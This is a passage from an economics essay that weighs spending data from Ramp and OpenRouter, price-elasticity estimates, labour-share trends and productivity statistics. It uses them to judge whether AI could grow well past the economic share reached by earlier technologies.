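Official statistics could miss the change because they have no row for AI, and the detailed industry figures are published only once a year. They could also give a false signal. If a company cancels a $100 software subscription and spends the $100 on AI, AI's share rises but the combined share of AI and computing doesn't, so the combined share is safer to watch.

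Private spending data arrive much sooner. Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, publishes monthly figures on what its customers spend on AI. The table uses the October figures in Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The last column shows what AI spending would be if US employers spent the same amount on each of the country's 160 million workers.

| Ramp customers | AI spending per employee per month | Per year | Relative to US GDP if every employer did the same |
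|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 | $196 | 0.1% |
| Top 10% of spenders | $801 | $9,600 | 5% |
| Top 1% of spenders | $10,200 | $122,000 | 62% |

The top 1 percent of firms spend more on AI per employee than the roughly $80,000 a year that the average American employee earns. This is the strongest sign in the spending data that AI could outgrow earlier technologies. But these firms are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

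For business spending to push AI past 5 percent of GDP, the typical firm would have to spend like today's top 10 percent. The median firm's spending rose by 93 cents in October, or 6 percent. If it kept growing 6 percent a month, it would take about five and a half years to reach the top 10 percent's level of $801. Customer support is a possible second market. Support teams' share of spending rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, but Kharazian notes that this work may suit cheaper models.

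### A first estimate of the response to price

Lower prices can raise AI's share only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI and everything else is above one. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025 allow a simple test. Spending on AI computing rose about 2.4 times, and the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell 16-fold, so the quantity rose about 39-fold (2.4 × 16). If price alone drove demand, then:

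σ = log 39 ÷ log 16 = 1.3

With σ at 1.3, another 16-fold price cut would more than double AI's share of output.

The weakness of this test is that the result is above one whenever spending rises while the price falls, whatever made spending rise. Between 1902 and 1917, the same calculation gives 1.8 for electricity, because power companies were also wiring new customers. Electricity sales were still only 3.8 percent of GDP in 1982, when fuel was expensive.

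AI also gained new users in 2025, many of them probably because a colleague recommended it or their employer bought it, and the price cut may have had little to do with their decision. If the number of users doubled for such reasons, spending per user rose only by a factor of 1.2.

New abilities also raised demand. A company that began paying for a coding agent in 2025 may have had no use for the weaker models of 2024 at any price. Caoui (2025) used people's choices between randomly paired answers to estimate how much consumers gained from chatbots. More intelligent models accounted for 61 percent of the average user's gain between 2024 and 2025.

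Korinek and McKelvey also didn't observe what customers paid. They estimated spending by assuming that chip rents and AI companies' profit margins stayed the same, and that half of computing always served users. The table shows how the estimate changes when some of these assumptions change.

| What happened in 2025 | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| Price alone drove demand | 1.3 |
| The part of computing that served users rose from 40% to 60% | 1.5 |
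| The part of computing that served users fell from 60% to 40% | 1.2 |
| Users doubled for reasons other than price | 1.1 |
| Users tripled for reasons other than price | 0.9 |

Official price indexes would make the test even less reliable. Korinek and McKelvey say that when statistical agencies report quality-adjusted price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year in fast-moving sectors such as semiconductors, those falls count as outliers. If an official index showed AI's price falling by 25 percent instead of 94 percent, the same rise in spending would imply a σ of about 4.

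### Direct estimates of demand

A better approach is to compare prices and usage for the same model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with data from OpenRouter, where several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices. Each of its 32,539 observations records how many tokens of one model one company sold on one day.

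The simplest comparison by Demirer and colleagues gave an elasticity of 0.55, meaning that a 1 percent lower price went with 0.55 percent more usage. That figure is too low because better models tend to cost more and also attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price. When they allowed for differences between models, the elasticity was 1.08. When they also allowed for lasting differences between sellers and compared prices only within the same model and day, it was 1.11. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a blog post by whoisnnamdi that also uses OpenRouter data, reports an elasticity of almost exactly one.

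Elasticities between sellers overstate how much total demand responds to price. If one seller cuts its price and takes customers from another, its sales rise but total usage doesn't. OpenRouter adds to this effect by automatically sending some requests to cheaper sellers. Demirer and colleagues therefore think that the market-wide elasticity is well below their figure of 1.11, and that lower prices don't raise total spending in the short run. They leave open whether lower prices raise spending over several years, because companies need time to find uses for AI.

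A sale by OpenAI shows how much switching matters. The company discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026 and also cut their list prices. For most of that time, Terra cost 60 percent less than before and Luna 90 percent less. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily usage rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol, a third model that kept its price. These figures imply price elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna, so spending on both models rose.

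But about three quarters of Terra and Luna's gain in market share came from OpenAI's rivals. The two models' combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose about 11-fold, nearly as much as their usage, so total usage there can't have grown by more than about a third. Usage of the two models then rose another 38 percent in the first six days after the discounts ended, which suggests that something besides price was also attracting customers.

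The newest figures cover many companies' total spending on AI, so they don't count switching between AI suppliers as growth. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025 and that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more on a resource as it becomes cheaper to use. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate an elasticity.

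Growth has slowed since then. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. It then fell by another 21 percent in about a month, while AI spending rose 1.65 percent in October. That implies about 29 percent more tokens and an elasticity (σ) of 1.07. At that elasticity, a tenfold price cut would raise AI's share by only about 17 percent, compared with a doubling if σ were 1.3.

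One month is too short to be conclusive, and the average price also falls when companies switch to weaker models. An AI company could run a much better test by giving a random group of customers a discount for a year and recording everything they spend on AI, including with its rivals.

### AI's price compared with wages

If AI's price stays near the wages of the people it replaces, the AI sector could earn a large part of those wages. Some list prices have risen. Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Amazon's chief executive said in the second quarter of 2026 that the company wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 or 2027.

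These are prices per token for models that keep improving, so they don't show what a given piece of work costs. The price of a fixed level of performance is still falling by more than 90 percent a year. It would be more useful to compare the full cost of a finished task, such as a closed customer complaint, with what a person charges for it. That full cost includes failed attempts and human checking, and official statistics don't record it.

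A good early sign would be the hourly rent of older chips holding steady or rising. This rent normally falls as faster chips arrive, but it wouldn't if older chips could still do valuable work and there were too few chips to meet demand. The recent rise in the price of computing could be an ordinary shortage, so to show that the pattern is breaking, the rent would have to stay high even after new chip factories opened, which takes several years.

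### Labour's share of income

Workers' share of income in US private business fell from 65 percent in 1950 to 58 percent in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti, and most of the fall came after 2000. The share was already falling before most companies used AI. A drop of a percentage point or more every year for several years would be much faster than that trend. A smaller drop would be hard to distinguish from the effects of recessions and earlier trends.

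Labour's share of income could fall well before AI's share of output looks large, because cheap AI can replace wages worth far more than the AI sector's revenue. The fall may be temporary if competition makes employers pass their savings on to customers, whose spending then pays other workers.

Data for exposed industries, such as software and call centres, should show the effect first, but they are easy to misread. When the bakery in the earlier example replaces $60 of its $140 in wages with software, labour's share of its value added falls from 64 to 36 percent if it owns the software, but only to 50 percent if it rents it. The economy loses the same $60 of wages either way. Falling labour shares in a few industries also wouldn't by themselves show that the pattern is breaking, since workers who left farms and factories found jobs elsewhere.

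So far, spending data suggest that companies mostly use AI alongside workers. In *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, Kharazian (2026) linked Ramp's spending data to workforce records for more than 21,000 US firms and found that firms that adopt AI increase employment by 10 percent and also hire more entry-level workers. Growing firms may be quicker to buy AI, and they may take customers from firms that then cut jobs, so the result is weak evidence about total employment.

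*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) examines which days Ramp's customers use AI. If AI agents worked around the clock without supervision, Sunday would account for about a seventh of weekly usage, or 14 percent. It accounted for 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The test can miss some replacement of workers, because an agent that an employee starts on Tuesday may do a week's work by Wednesday, and a customer service chatbot is busiest when customers are awake.

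### Labour in the AI supply chain

AI companies employ few people relative to their revenue. Tunguz cites Epoch AI's figures of about $14 million in revenue per employee at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. If each employee cost $1 million a year, pay would take about 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue and 15 percent of OpenAI's.

The rest of the supply chain needs more labour. Suppose a developer pays its own staff 10 cents of every dollar it earns and spends 58 cents on computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. If 30 percent of that 58 cents eventually goes to chip designers, factory workers, builders and other workers, labour's share of the dollar is at least 27 percent.

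The trend would be more useful than an estimate for a single year. If AI's output grew tenfold while the supply chain's workforce barely grew, a shortage of workers would be unlikely to limit further growth. Revenue per employee can mislead because it also rises when a shortage lets companies charge more. Official US statistics would miss much of the labour, since many of the chips come from Taiwan and South Korea. Researchers would have to combine several countries' accounts, which usually appear years late.

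### Prices in sectors AI can't do

Cheaper cognitive work should make plumbing, child care and nursing relatively more expensive. That could happen whether AI is a complement to this work or a good substitute for it, so the price alone is a weak signal. If AI is a complement, people will keep buying the work and its share of output will rise. If AI is a good substitute, that share will fall. If robots learn to do the work, its relative price will fall too.

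Consumer price data come out every month, but the effect on prices would be small at first. If AI halved costs over five years in industries that produce a tenth of output, and those industries passed on all the savings, other prices would rise by about 5 percent relative to the average, or 1 percent a year. US services became 1.6 percent a year more expensive relative to goods between 1946 and 2011, so researchers would need many years of data to detect the change. US health care shows no clear sign of this effect yet, since federal officials attribute recent growth in health spending mainly to changes in the care people use.

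### Output per hour

Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Acemoglu estimates less than 0.1 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in a reply to him, estimate 0.7 points. Both are compatible with a small AI sector, since electricity added about a point a year in the 1920s. Growth several points faster than normal would be much harder to explain without machines replacing labour on a large scale.

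Korinek and McKelvey wrote in May 2026 that productivity statistics had "barely ticked up". That counts against a large effect so far, but a small effect would take years to show up in these statistics. If annual growth in output per hour typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, researchers would need about 18 years of data to be fairly sure that growth had risen by 0.7 points, and about 9 years for a 1-point rise. A 5-point rise would stand out within a year or two.

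Official figures could also miss part of the gain. If AI helps a lawyer give better advice for the same fee, statisticians will miss the improvement unless they can measure the quality of advice. Korinek and McKelvey accept earlier findings that similar errors in measuring the internet's gains were too small to explain slow productivity growth, but they expect larger errors if AI replaces labour.

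### Evidence that fits both cases

An investment boom reflects what companies expect to earn, which may differ greatly from what customers later spend. After the telecom boom of the late 1990s, for example, the sector's share of output was slightly smaller than before.

Benchmark scores also can't show whether the pattern is breaking, because AI gets much better at cognitive work whether the pattern breaks or holds. In the weak-links model, AI's share of output shrinks as it improves at the tasks it already does. Scores would be more informative if they measured work that companies still need people for, such as rewiring a house or running a project for months.

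Fast growth from a small base can also happen whether the pattern is holding or breaking. Businesses' average monthly spending on AI tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. Some of that growth may not last. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to link the extra spending to more value for customers.
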